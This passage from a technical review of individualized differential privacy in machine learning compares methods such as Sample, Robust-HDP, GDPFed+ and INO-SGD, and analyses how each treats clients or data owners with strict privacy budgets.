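|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 98.2 | 97.0 | 86.6 | 61.0 | 44.2 |
| All loose | 96.5 | 95.1 | 80.9 | 50.1 | 30.1 |
| 34% strict, 43% middle, 23% loose | 95.9 | 94.6 | 79.3 | 44.6 | 26.5 |
| 54% strict, 37% middle, 9% loose | 95.4 | 93.5 | 78.2 | 41.9 | 25.4 |
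| All strict | 93.9 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 38.4 | 16.8 |

Even when 54 per cent of clients had strict budgets, individual budgets gave higher accuracy than a uniform strict budget, by an average of 2.2 points when clients' data were similar and 5.7 points when they were dissimilar. The second average depends heavily on CIFAR-10, where the uniform model's accuracy of 16.8 per cent was not far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Lange and colleagues report one figure for each setting and don't measure variation between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

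Training everyone at the strictest budget is also an easy baseline to beat. *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (2026) proposes a stronger one, where the trainer leaves out the owners with the strictest budgets and picks one shared budget for the rest. Lange and colleagues did not test this. Boenisch and colleagues tested something similar on MNIST, and it almost matched Sample, but the remaining images still covered every digit.

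### The comparison with Scale

Lange and colleagues' example of Scale in federated training is a method from *Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (Aldaghri, Mahdavifar and Beirami, 2021). In this method, the server clips all updates to the same threshold, whereas the Scale of Boenisch and colleagues gives owners different thresholds. The server then averages the updates separately for each budget group and adds the noise that each group needs. Finally, it combines the group averages, giving each strict client a weight r, between 0 and 1, relative to a loose client.

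Both methods were tested on Federated MNIST with 95 per cent of clients at ε = 0.6 and 5 per cent with no privacy. Aldaghri and colleagues' method reached 86.9 per cent accuracy, and Lange and colleagues' method reached 90.8 per cent. Lange and colleagues conclude that Sample's advantage over Scale is larger in federated training than in centralised training.

The comparison does not support this, because the two teams trained different networks. Without privacy, Aldaghri and colleagues' small network, with one hidden layer of 50 units, reached only 89.65 per cent accuracy, while Lange and colleagues' convolutional network reached 97.0. Privacy lowered accuracy by 2.8 points in the first network and 6.2 in the second. The smaller drop doesn't show that Scale is better either, since the networks may differ in how well they tolerate noise. A fair comparison would use the same network for both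 methods.

An unlimited budget puts no limit on the sampling rate, so under Sample all 169 clients without privacy could join every round, more than five times the intended total of 30. Lange and colleagues must have capped these clients' rate, but they do not explain how.

### How strict clients fared

Lange and colleagues report one accuracy figure per model, measured on each dataset's original test set. They give no results by client or by budget group.

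Aldaghri and colleagues did report results by group. On Federated MNIST, the private clients averaged 77.6 per cent accuracy when all clients trained at ε = 0.6. When 5 per cent of clients gave up privacy and the private clients' weight was 0.01, the private clients' accuracy rose to 85.4 per cent, still 4.6 points below the non-private clients' 90.0 per cent. Aldaghri and colleagues chose the best weight by trial and error and did not count the privacy loss from doing so.

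They also ran a test in which it mattered what data the loose clients held. They gave each of 2,000 clients images of a single MNIST digit, with ε = 3.6 for 1,900 of them and no privacy for the other 100. In one version, the 100 loose clients were chosen at random, so together they held every digit. In the other, they all held 7s. The table shows each group's average accuracy in per cent.

| Weight of a strict client | Loose clients random: strict | Loose clients random: loose | Loose clients hold 7s: strict | Loose clients hold 7s: loose |
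|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.6 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 90.0 |
| 0.1 | 90.6 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 97.5 |
| 0.025 | 92.3 | 93.0 | 86.6 | 98.2 |
| 0 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 7.1 | 100 |

With a weight of 0, the server trains only on the loose clients, as Sample would if the strict clients' sampling rate fell to zero. When the loose clients held every digit, the strict clients' accuracy was 90.6 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent when all 2,000 clients trained at ε = 3.6. When the loose clients held only 7s, the model evidently labelled every image a 7, and the strict clients' accuracy collapsed.

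Less extreme weights did much less damage. With 19 strict clients for every loose one, a weight of 0.025 gave the loose group about twice the influence of the strict group, but the strict clients' accuracy was only 3.4 points lower than at a weight of 0.1. A large number of strict clients can partly offset the influence each one loses.

### A prediction for strict clients with distinctive data

Lange and colleagues did not run this experiment, so the following is a prediction from the two-owner condition. Under client-level Sample, every client has the same clipping threshold, so a group's maximum influence is its number of clients times their sampling rate. With 34 per cent of clients strict, the estimated rates give the strict group about a fifth of the total influence. If the strict clients all held one kind of data and the rest held another, the strict clients' loss would start to rise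 once the angle between the two groups' gradients exceeded about 104 degrees, leaving out the theorem's error term. With 54 per cent of clients strict, the limit would be about 126 degrees.

A client with a strict privacy budget is safer when many others have similar data and the same budget. If one hospital at ε = 1 trained with nine at ε = 3, the nine together would have about 23 times its influence, and its loss could rise whenever the angle between its update and their combined update exceeded about 93 degrees.

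The experiments of Lange and colleagues do not test this prediction, because the harmful case requires strict clients to hold data that the loose clients lack. Individual clients held unusual mixes of classes, but Lange and colleagues describe no link between a client's data and its budget. If there was none, the loose clients as a group would still hold every class, much as in the version of the MNIST test with random loose clients, where strict clients did well.

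### Later work on unequal selection

Rahimi and Kalogerias (2025), in *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging*, explain why more rounds may not help clients that participate less often. They study training without privacy, in which clients join at unequal rates and the server averages whatever updates arrive. For convex losses, they prove that training minimizes a weighted average of the clients' losses, where each client's weight is its expected share of the server's average. If one client joins every round and another joins half of them, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Clients can therefore face a lasting bias like the one Tian and colleagues describe for records. *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging* (2023) warns that such a bias may discriminate against clients that participate less.

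Without privacy, the server can correct the bias by dividing each update by the client's chance of selection. Under Sample, this would cancel the protection that strict clients get from being selected less often. A client with ε = 1 is selected about 2.6 times less often than one with ε = 3, so its updates would have to count 2.6 times as much, and hiding them would take 2.6 times the noise. Tian and colleagues rule out enlarging strict owners' gradients for the same reason.

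In *Differentially Private Federated Learning With Time-Adaptive Privacy Spending*, Kiani, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) instead vary the sampling rate over time. Clients take part less often in early rounds, when the model learns coarse features that tolerate noise, and save some of their budget for later. Kiani and colleagues show theoretically that strict clients benefit most from uneven spending. Their method beat the baselines in overall accuracy on four datasets. However, if strict clients held distinctive data, taking part less often early on could deepen the initial drop in their accuracy, while taking part more often later could speed up the recovery. Testing this would require measuring each budget group's accuracy throughout training.

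*Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-Level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (Xu, Hu and Kotevska, 2025) describes a method for an untrusted server. It uses distributed differential privacy, so the server sees only a noisy sum for each budget group. An optimizer chooses each group's sampling rate to limit the error from noise. On FashionMNIST, with 6,000 clients and 50 rounds, the rates were 0.69 per cent at ε = 0.5, 1.89 per cent at ε = 1.5 and 3.42 per cent at ε = 3. At these rates, about 71 per cent of clients with the strictest budget would never be sampled, compared with 18 per cent of those with the loosest.

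The server then widens the gap by giving more weight to groups with more selected clients. It multiplies each group's sum by a weight proportional to the square of the number selected. The sum's maximum size also grows in proportion to that number, so the group's maximum influence grows with its cube. On CIFAR-10, the third of clients with the loosest privacy budgets had a sampling rate 4.6 times that of the strictest third, so they could have about 100 times the influence.

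This method had the highest overall accuracy of the private methods on all four datasets that Xu and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-10, it beat a uniform strict budget by 6.7 points when clients had similar data but by only 2.4 when their data differed most. Lange and colleagues instead found larger gains on dissimilar data, so it is still unclear how differences between clients affect the benefit. Xu and colleagues report only overall accuracy, even though their weights make an accuracy gap between budget groups likely. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) likewise chooses clients partly by how much noise their budgets require, and reports test accuracy gains of up to 10 per cent on CIFAR-10.

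## Clients that add their own noise

In Lange and colleagues' system, a trusted server adds the noise, so an update from a client with a small privacy budget counts as much as any other in the rounds that client joins. When clients don't trust the server, each adds its own noise, and those with smaller budgets must add more. The clients in FedFDP also added their own noise, but they all had the same budget. When budgets differ, the server receives noisier updates from clients with smaller budgets and can reduce average error by relying on them less.

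### Two clients with unequal noise

Suppose that two clients each send the server one number, with noise of variance 1 from the loose client and 9 from the strict one. The required variance is roughly proportional to 1/ε², so this is about the difference between ε = 3 and ε = 1. If the server gives the loose client a weight of w and the strict client a weight of 1 − w, the combined noise has variance

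w² + 9(1 − w)².

Suppose two clients add independent noise with variances 1 and 9, and the server combines their updates with weights w and 1 − w. Equal weights give a noise variance of 2.5. The lowest possible variance is 0.9, at w = 0.9. In general, the noise is lowest when each client's weight is proportional to one divided by its variance, which is called inverse-variance weighting.

If both clients' numbers estimate the same quantity, weights of 0.9 for the loose client and 0.1 for the strict client are best for both. But if, without noise, the loose client would send +1 and the strict client −1, their unweighted average would be 0, while the weighted sum would be 0.8 on average. The model would then move almost entirely in the loose client's direction.

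Even then, the unequal weights have a lower expected squared error in any single round, at 1.54 (0.9 from noise plus 0.64 from bias) compared with 2.5 for equal weights. Over many rounds, equal weights do better, because independent noise partly cancels while the bias is always in the same direction. If the clients kept sending the same numbers for 100 rounds, the total would be off by about 16 with equal weights, all from noise, and by about 80 with unequal weights, almost all from bias.

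In IDP-SGD and client-level Sample, the privacy budget itself caps a strict owner's influence. Here each client adds its own noise before sending its update, so nothing the server does with the noisy updates can weaken the client's privacy guarantee. The server could weight all clients equally without using any more of anyone's budget, but the model would be noisier. The imbalance therefore comes from the server's choice of what to minimize.

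### Weighting updates by their estimated noise

Malekmohammadi, Yu and Cao (2024), in *Noise-Aware Algorithm for Heterogeneous Differentially Private Federated Learning*, apply inverse-variance weighting to record-level privacy. Each client runs DP-SGD on its own records with the noise its privacy budget requires, then sends the update. Their method, Robust-HDP, chooses weights w_i that sum to 1 and minimize Σ w_i² σ_i², where σ_i² is the total noise variance in client i's update. The solution is w_i ∝ 1/σ_i².

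The variance depends on more than the privacy budget. It is approximately

σ_i² ≈ (K N_i / b_i) · η² p C² z_i² / b_i².

The fraction in brackets is the number of local steps in K passes over N_i records with batches of b_i. The rest is the noise from one step, where η is the learning rate, p the number of model parameters, C the clipping threshold and z_i the noise multiplier. The multiplier has to rise with the batch size. Substituting the paper's formula for z_i cancels N_i and leaves a variance roughly proportional to 1/(b_i ε_i)².

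Batch size therefore matters about as much as the privacy budget. A client with ε = 0.5 and batches of 128 sends an update with about a quarter of the noise variance of one with ε = 2 and batches of 16. Under this rule, a hospital with a strict privacy budget and good hardware could outweigh a clinic with a looser budget that lacks the memory for large batches.

The server does not know the variances, so it estimates them. It arranges the clients' updates as the columns of a matrix, then uses robust principal component analysis to split the matrix into two parts. One part has a simple structure that the columns share and represents what the clients agree on. The other has large entries in only a few places, and the server treats it as noise. The server's estimate of each client's variance is the squared length of that client's column in the noise part.

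This method works best when a few clients are much noisier than the others. In one simulated system of 20 clients, 14 had far less noise than the other six. On FashionMNIST with privacy budgets (ε) between 0.2 and 5, the noise in the combined update matched the theoretical minimum to within rounding. Weighting clients in proportion to ε gave 13 times as much noise, and weighting them by dataset size gave over 200 times as much.

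Robust-HDP doesn't require clients to report their budgets, so a client can't increase its weight by claiming a larger ε than it uses. When Malekmohammadi and colleagues had one client overstate its budget, accuracy fell under the methods that weight by reported ε, but not under Robust-HDP. Its noise estimates can also reveal information that clients might want to hide, since an unusually noisy update suggests a small batch or a strict budget.

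Their main experiments used 20 clients with similar data, batch sizes of 16 to 128 and 200 rounds of training. The table gives the average test accuracy (%) across clients for the four settings they highlight.

| Dataset and budgets | Robust-HDP | PFA | Weights proportional to ε | Weights by dataset size | Strictest ε for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε near 0.2, 0.5 or 1 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 34.3 |
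| FashionMNIST, ε from 0.2 to 2 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 70.2 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ε near 0.2, 0.5 or 2 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 27.7 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ε near 2, 5 or 20 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 30.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |

Robust-HDP had the highest accuracy in 27 of the 36 combinations of four datasets and nine privacy budget distributions. Most of the exceptions had fairly loose budgets.

PFA, a method from 2021, limits what strict clients contribute more than giving them a low weight would. It projects their updates onto the main directions in which the loose clients' updates vary. Malekmohammadi and colleagues ran it with a single direction, so the projection removed any part of a strict client's update at right angles to that direction. A strict client with distinctive data can then add very little to what the model learns from the loose clients.

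### When the clients' data differ

Malekmohammadi and colleagues also tested Robust-HDP on 60 clients who each held at most eight of the ten MNIST digits. Robust-HDP had the highest accuracy for five of the nine distributions of privacy budgets when every client used batches of 128, but for only four when batch sizes varied. In the worst case, with 60 per cent of clients near ε = 0.2 and the rest near 0.5, its accuracy was 61.8 per cent, compared with 68.1 per cent for PFA.

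In one of the runs with varying batch sizes, six of the 60 clients held more than half of the total weight. One client with batches of 128 and the second-largest privacy budget had a weight of about 0.18, compared with about 0.05 when all clients used the same batch size and 0.017 under equal weighting. The weights were still close to those that minimize noise, so poor estimates did not cause the concentration. Malekmohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing noise no longer gives the most accurate model when data and batch sizes both differ.

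The same problem appears in their convergence proof, where the bound on the final error contains a penalty that grows with the squared difference between each client's weight and its share of the data. The weighting rule minimizes the noise but leaves out this penalty, so it sets no lower limit on a strict client's weight.

One proposal is for clients with little memory to add up gradients from several small batches before each step, so that every client has the same effective batch size. This removes the disadvantage of poor hardware but makes rounds slower. Clients with strict privacy budgets would still have the lowest weights, because their budgets would then account for nearly all the remaining difference in noise.

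### Selecting clients by their budgets

A server can also favour loose clients by selecting them more often. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Bias*, worked out an early version of this idea, called DPFL-BCS. Each client spreads its budget over the rounds it joins, so the noise in each of its updates grows with the number of rounds. With Gaussian noise, the server chooses the number of rounds T_n for each client n to minimize

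A Σ T_n² Φ_n + B Σ T_n Γ_n, with Φ_n = ln(1/δ_n) / (|D_n| ε_n)².

A and B are constants of the learning problem, and |D_n| is the number of records client n holds. Γ_n measures how unusual the client's data are. It is the best shared model's loss on that client's data minus the loss of the best model for that client alone.

If all clients have similar data, every Γ_n is zero and the solution is T_n ∝ (|D_n| ε_n)² / ln(1/δ_n). A client at ε = 3 would then join nine times as often as one at ε = 1 with the same amount of data. With Laplace noise, it would join only three times as often.

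When Γ_n is positive, the solution becomes T_n ∝ (λ − BΓ_n)/Φ_n, where λ is a constant that makes the rounds add up to the planned total. A client with unusual data therefore joins less often, and never joins if BΓ_n exceeds λ. A strict client with unusual data loses rounds for both reasons. This suits a server that wants fast convergence on average, but it can exclude clients whose data the others can't replace.

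Ma and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with 20 training in each of 200 rounds. The server used the first ten rounds to estimate the constants and each Γ_n from noisy losses that the clients reported. They reported accuracy gains of 30 to 40 per cent on the server's test set under extremely unequal budgets.

### Balancing noise against fair selection

*Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, from February 2026, adds a term that pulls selection back towards each client's share of the data. Its setting is also record-level privacy with noise added by the clients, and the server follows the protocol but may try to learn from what it receives. Clients report their budgets and dataset sizes before training. The server then chooses selection probabilities p_k that minimize

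d + √(d² + η Σ p_k² V_k), with d = Σ |p_k − u_k|.

u_k is client k's share of all records, so d measures how far selection departs from being proportional to those shares. V_k is the noise variance that client k's budget requires for each time the server selects it, and η is a tuning weight (unrelated to the learning rate) that also accounts for the number of model parameters. The selection probability is squared because selecting a client more often increases both its share of the average and the noise in each of its updates.

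In the two-client example, with V = 1 and V = 9 and equal amounts of data, the optimal selection probabilities depend heavily on η. For η up to 0.625, they are exactly equal, because even a small departure from equality does more harm than the lower noise offsets. At η = 1, the loose client (V = 1) has a probability of 0.59, and at η = 10 it has 0.82. As η grows further, the probabilities approach 0.9 and 0.1, the inverse-variance solution.

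The paper proves that the optimum gives every client a selection probability above zero. Raising a client's probability slightly from zero brings selection closer to proportional and adds almost no noise, because the noise term is quadratic. This guarantee is weak because it sets no minimum above zero, and inverse-variance weights are also always above zero.

In the paper's main CIFAR-10 experiments, about 30 per cent of clients had budgets near 0.5 and the rest had budgets near 10. By the paper's formula, with each client using a tenth of its records per step, V is about 32 times as large at ε = 0.5 as at ε = 10. With a very large η, the clients with budgets near 0.5 would get only about 1.3 per cent of the selections. The distance term prevents this only if the trainer keeps η moderate, and the trainer tunes η for overall accuracy.

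The experiments compared this rule with selecting clients by dataset size and with selecting those with the highest loss. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, each client had a privacy budget drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the server made ten selections per round. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, first with clients holding similar data and then with data split by class.

| Selection rule | MNIST, similar | MNIST, split by class | FashionMNIST, similar | FashionMNIST, split by class |
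|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-aware | 68.7 | 67.6 | 53.5 | 48.9 |
| By dataset size | 28.0 | 14.9 | 14.7 | 10.7 |
| Highest loss | 32.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 20.4 |

The gains are large, but the baselines are weak. Several have accuracy close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, probably because of the clients' privacy budgets. When budgets can be anywhere between 0 and 1, about one client in a hundred has ε below 0.01. By the same formula, such a client needs at least 300 times the noise variance of a client at ε = 0.5, yet selection by dataset size picks it as often as any other. Leaving out the few strictest clients might have improved the baselines a great deal, but the experiments did not include this comparison.

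On CIFAR-10 with mostly dissimilar data, the rule reached 32.4 per cent accuracy, while both baselines stayed below 23 per cent. The advantage was about 10 points when the two groups of budgets centred on 0.5 and 10, and about 4 points when they centred on 2 and 8. The rule therefore helps average accuracy most when budgets are furthest apart, which is also when there is the most reason to pass over strict clients.

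### Sampling rates for groups of clients

Xu and colleagues designed their client-level method, which shows the server only a noisy sum for each budget group, in two versions. The basic one, GDPFed, samples all groups at the same rate. For group m, they prove that the noise multiplier z_m is large enough if

z_m² ≥ 7 q_m² T (ε_m + 2 ln(1/δ)) / ε_m²,

where q_m is the group's sampling rate, T is the number of rounds, and ε_m is the smallest budget in the group.

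The improved version, GDPFed+, also chooses the sampling rates to minimize an upper bound on the remaining training error. In this bound, the noise from each group contributes an amount proportional to ω_m² z_m² / r_m², where r_m is the number of clients sampled from the group and ω_m is the group's weight, which is proportional to r_m². The only constraint on the rates is that the total number of sampled clients stays fixed.

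By the formula above, z_m² and r_m² both grow with the square of the sampling rate, so the rate cancels in z_m²/r_m² and matters only through the weights. For groups of equal size, minimizing the noise then gives rates proportional to

ε_m / √(ε_m + 2 ln(1/δ)).

On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 2, 6 and 12, this gives rates of 3.6, 9.6 and 16.8 per cent, within a tenth of a point of those Xu and colleagues report. The weights ω_m are the inverse-variance weights for the groups' average updates, but the server applies them to sums, so groups with looser budgets benefit a second time. On FashionMNIST, with budgets of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the weights are 3, 23 and 74 per cent. Including the size of the sums, the third of clients with the strictest budget has less than 1 per cent of the maximum influence.

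The formula also greatly overstates how much noise the strict group needs. At equal sampling rates, it gives about 32 times as much noise variance for ε = 0.5 as for ε = 3. In the FashionMNIST runs, the squared noise multipliers were 2.26 and 0.53, a ratio of about 4. With the optimized rates they became 1.42 and 0.70, but the strict group then had about 14 clients per round and the loose group 68. After dividing each group's sum by its number of clients, the strict group's noise variance was about 50 times the loose group's. Most of this disparity came from the optimization, which sampled the strict group so rarely that its noise was averaged over fewer clients.

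GDPFed+ also deletes the smallest entries of each group's noisy sum, on the assumption that they are mostly noise. The server keeps the largest 70 per cent of entries for the strict group, 80 per cent for the middle group and 90 per cent for the loose group. The table shows how much each part of the method adds to test accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Shakespeare text | Average |
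|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest ε for all | 71.9 | 40.8 | 32.1 | 35.0 | 44.9 |
| GDPFed, equal sampling rates | 74.0 | 59.1 | 34.0 | 37.6 | 51.2 |
| With optimized rates | 75.7 | 70.9 | 38.0 | 41.7 | 56.6 |
| With optimized rates and deleted entries (GDPFed+) | 75.8 | 71.1 | 38.8 | 42.0 | 56.9 |
| No privacy | 79.0 | 84.1 | 56.4 | 60.6 | 70.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement over GDPFed comes from the new rates and the weights that depend on them, which give the loose groups more influence. The clients in the three image datasets had similar data, so the strict clients probably benefited too.

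The fixed total gives strict clients some protection, but only when there are many of them, because the server then needs them to fill the rounds. On CIFAR-10 with 600 clients, GDPFed+ sampled seven strict clients per round when they made up a third of all clients and 14 when they made up half. Overall accuracy fell from 38.8 to 36.0 per cent between the two cases.

### What the rules do to the strict client

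The table compares these rules on the two-client example. It assumes that, without noise, the loose client would send +1 and the strict client −1, so treating them equally gives an average update of 0. For GDPFed+, the two clients stand for two groups of equal size, with rates that follow its noise formula.

| Rule | Loose client's share | Strict client's share | Noise variance | Average update |
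|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Privacy-aware selection, η = 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.87 | 0.18 |
| Proportional to ε | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| Privacy-aware selection, η = 10 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Inverse variance (Robust-HDP) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GDPFed+ | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

GDPFed+ gives clients with looser privacy guarantees more weight than would minimize noise, so it has more bias and slightly more noise than inverse-variance weighting.

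None of these papers reports how strict clients fared. Xu and colleagues and the February 2026 paper give only the accuracy of the shared model. Malekmohammadi and colleagues give some results for individual clients, but from runs in which every client had the same ε and batch size, while the amount of data and the mix of classes differed. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, the client with the fewest records reached 34.9 per cent accuracy under Robust-HDP, 30.7 under equal weights and 29.5 under weights by dataset size. At ε = 0.6, the figures were 15.3, 27.8 and 14.8. These results for a single client are too erratic to support much of a conclusion, and because every client had the same ε, they can't show what happens to strict clients.

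The accuracy figures for the shared model also come from favourable conditions. Where clients' data differed, the experiments drew the privacy budgets independently of the data, so the clients with loose budgets together probably held every class. If only clients with strict budgets had held certain classes, the shared model would have had to learn those classes from updates given the low weights in the table.

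A minimum weight for strict clients would limit the harm with a modest increase in noise. In the two-client example, raising the strict client's share from 0.1 to 0.3 halves the bias, from 0.8 to 0.4, and increases the noise variance from 0.9 to 1.3, still about half the variance under equal weights.

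## INO-SGD: giving less weight to records already learned

A trainer using IDP-SGD cannot give strict owners more weight without exceeding their privacy budgets, whereas a server whose clients add their own noise can. The trainer can only reduce what the loose owners contribute, and reducing it evenly wastes privacy budget that those owners were willing to use.

Tian and colleagues propose INO-SGD (individualized noisy ordered SGD), which ranks the records in each batch by loss and gives less weight to those with the lowest loss, whoever owns them. In their experiments, accuracy improved for owners with strict privacy requirements, and overall accuracy usually held steady or rose.

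### Why the usual repairs fail

Trainers often handle a rare class by showing the model its examples more often. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding k copies of each rare record multiplies the ε of the training that follows by as much as k + 1. In the earlier example, an owner at ε = 8 had ten times the influence of an owner at ε = 0.6. Adding nine copies of each of the stricter owner's records would close that gap but weaken its guarantee to ε = 6.

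Generating new records doesn't help either. SMOTE, a popular method, creates each new record at a random point between two similar existing ones. One original record can affect many of the new ones, and the bound Rosenblatt and colleagues prove on the privacy loss grows exponentially with the number of features.

Another standard remedy is to multiply the loss on rare records by a weight, but clipping can undo this, as it does in FedFDP. For example, a weight of 3 turns the gradient (6, 8) into (18, 24), but clipping at a threshold of 5 shortens both to (3, 4). Multiplying the gradient after clipping would have an effect, but the record could then change the model more than its owner's privacy budget allows.

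One way around the problem is to generate artificial records with a differentially private method and rebalance those, because further processing of a private output does not weaken its privacy guarantee. This approach performed best on average in Rosenblatt and colleagues' tests on tables with two classes, though they say it does worse when records have many features, as images do. With individual budgets, the quality of each owner's artificial records would also be limited by that owner's ε. Tian and colleagues do not test this approach.

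They do test dropping data at random from the owners with above-average budgets. In one setting, an owner with ε = 1 holds pictures of fish and an owner with ε = 5 holds pictures of vehicles, all from CIFAR-100. In the other, ten owners each hold one class of CIFAR-10, with budgets from ε = 6 to ε = 15. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Fish and vehicles | CIFAR-10 |
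|---|---|---|
| IDP-SGD on all records | 46.4 | 63.4 |
| 10% of loose owners' data dropped | 43.9 | 62.5 |
| 30% dropped | 42.9 | 60.4 |
| 50% dropped | 40.7 | 56.5 |
| INO-SGD | 48.7 | 66.7 |

Dropping data also made the results less stable. On fish and vehicles, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.5 points with all the data to 2.5 when half of the loose owner's data was dropped. The table covers only overall accuracy, so it does not show whether the strict owners benefited. Tian and colleagues also object that, with many owners, the trainer would have to choose a separate share to drop for each one, and that a random cut removes some of the loose owners' difficult records, which the model still needs.

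Inspecting records before training to choose which ones to drop creates a privacy problem. Adding one record could change whether many others are dropped, so the training sets with and without that record might differ by far more than one record.

### How INO-SGD sets the weights

INO-SGD samples and clips records as IDP-SGD does. It then sorts the batch by loss, highest first, and lays the records end to end along a line, where each record has a length equal to its clipping threshold.

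An importance function gives every point on this line a score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 except in a tail of fixed length γ at the low-loss end, where it falls below 1. A record's weight is the average score over its stretch of the line. The algorithm multiplies each clipped gradient by its weight, sums the results, adds the usual noise and updates the model.

Suppose a batch holds four records with a threshold of 1 each, the tail has length 2, and the score falls linearly from 1 to 0 across the tail. The two records with the highest losses lie outside the tail and keep a weight of 1. The other two get weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

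Adding a fifth record with the lowest loss shifts the tail along by 1, so the weights become 1, 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.25. The third record's weight rises by 0.25, the fourth's rises by 0.5, and the fifth record adds 0.25. These changes total 1, the new record's threshold. One record's influence on the sum therefore stays within its limit, even though it also changes the weights of others.

Simpler selection rules break this limit. If the algorithm kept only the two records with the highest losses, a new record with a high loss would replace another in the sum. If their gradients pointed in opposite directions, the sum would change by 2, and by the Rényi formula the step would use four times as much of the new record's budget.

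The tail's length must also be the same for every batch. If the tail always covered half the line, a new record with the highest loss would lengthen it from 2 to 2.5. The new record would add a gradient of length up to 1, and the weights of three other records would fall by a total of 0.25, so the sum could change by 1.25.

Discarding a fixed number of the lowest-loss records comes closest to working. It is equivalent to INO-SGD with a score of zero throughout the tail, and it keeps within the limit when all thresholds are equal. It can exceed the limit under Scale, where thresholds differ. In the CIFAR-10 run of Boenisch and colleagues, the thresholds were 0.244 at ε = 1 and 0.574 at ε = 3. If an owner with ε = 1 added a record with a very low loss, that record could be discarded in place of one with ε = 3. A gradient of length 0.574 would then return to the sum, although the first owner's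 budget allows a change of only 0.244.

INO-SGD avoids this by measuring the tail in threshold length instead of number of records, so a strict record shifts the others by only its own small threshold. This measure also determines how much weight each owner keeps. Suppose two strict records with thresholds of 0.5 have the highest losses, two loose records with thresholds of 1.5 have the lowest, and the tail is again 2 long. The strict records keep their full weight, while the loose records get weights of about 0.96 and 0.375, which cuts the loose records' combined maximum length from 3 to 2.

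Tian and colleagues shape the tail with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. With both equal to 1, the score falls in a straight line, as in the examples. In general the tail removes a length of γα/(α + β) from the batch, so a larger α removes more and a larger β removes less. (The paper's main text describes the effects the other way round, but its formula and its ablation tests agree with this version.)

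INO-SGD's extra steps take almost no time. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 11.89 seconds with INO-SGD and 11.80 with IDP-SGD, a difference well within the variation between passes.

### Why one record stays within its limit

The proof generalizes the five-record example. Adding a record to the batch does not change the losses of the others, because each loss depends only on its own record and the current model. The existing records therefore stay in the same order, with the new one inserted at some position.

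Call the newcomer's threshold C_a, and let f be the importance function once it has joined. Records with a lower loss than the newcomer keep their distance from the end of the line, so their weights do not change. Records with a higher loss are now further from the end by C_a. A record that occupies the stretch from c₁ to c₂ gains at most

∫ [f(c) − f(c + C_a)] dc, taken from c₁ to c₂,

in the length of its weighted gradient, because clipping has already limited that gradient to c₂ − c₁. The stretches of the higher-loss records join up without gaps, so most terms cancel in the total. What remains is the integral of f over the first C_a of the line, minus its integral over the newcomer's own stretch. The newcomer's own gradient adds at most that second integral, which cancels too. The whole change is therefore at most

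∫ f(c) dc from 0 to C_a, which is at most C_a,

because f never exceeds 1. Removing a record is the same change in reverse.

Each step therefore has the same limit as a step of IDP-SGD, and the Rényi formula gives the same privacy guarantee for the same sampling rates, thresholds and noise. Ranking uses no extra privacy budget because the losses and the order never leave the trainer, and outsiders see only what follows from the noisy sum. The trainer could also rank by something other than loss, as long as it is computed for each record separately.

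### What the ranking can and cannot correct

Tian and colleagues show that INO-SGD in effect minimizes a weighted average of the records' losses that gives the largest losses the largest weights. The proof leaves out clipping and noise. Economists use such averages to compare income distributions, because lowering a large loss counts for more than raising a small one by the same amount. With the weights 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.25, losses of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a weighted total of 8.75. Lowering the second loss by 0.5 and raising the last by 0.5 leaves the plain average unchanged but reduces the weighted total to 8.375.

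However, the average still covers an unbalanced dataset. Under Sample, records with looser privacy requirements appear in it more often, in proportion to their sampling rates. Ranking takes some weight away from these copies but does not remove them.

In the earlier one-parameter example, the strict owner's loss is lowest at θ = −1 and the loose owner's at θ = 1, and both have a threshold of 1. Suppose the tail covers half the expected batch length and falls linearly. Near the end of training, the loose owner's records have the lower losses, so the tail reduces only their weights. The table shows how much this changes where training settles.

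| Loose owner's sampling rate | Method | Settles at θ = | Strict owner's loss | Loose owner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times the strict owner's | IDP-SGD | 0.62 | 1.30 | 0.07 |
| 2.6 times | INO-SGD | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 10 times | IDP-SGD | 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.005 |
| 10 times | INO-SGD | 0.86 | 1.73 | 0.010 |

This tail removes a quarter of the batch's total length. It reduces the loose owner's influence from 2.6 times the strict owner's to 1.7 times, but from ten times to only about 7. In the second case, the angle between the gradients at which the strict owner's loss starts to rise increases only from 96 degrees to about 98. INO-SGD therefore corrects a moderate imbalance well but a severe one hardly at all, unless the trainer chooses a much harsher tail.

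Ranking by loss also helps strict owners only when their records have high losses, so a strict owner with easy data may have its own records in the tail. Tian and colleagues tried ranking by strictness first and by loss only within each owner, which would put every strict owner's records ahead of those of looser owners. With ten owners on CIFAR-10, the loosest owner's records were then always last, and the model's accuracy on that owner's class never exceeded 0.2 per cent.

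### Results on images and surnames

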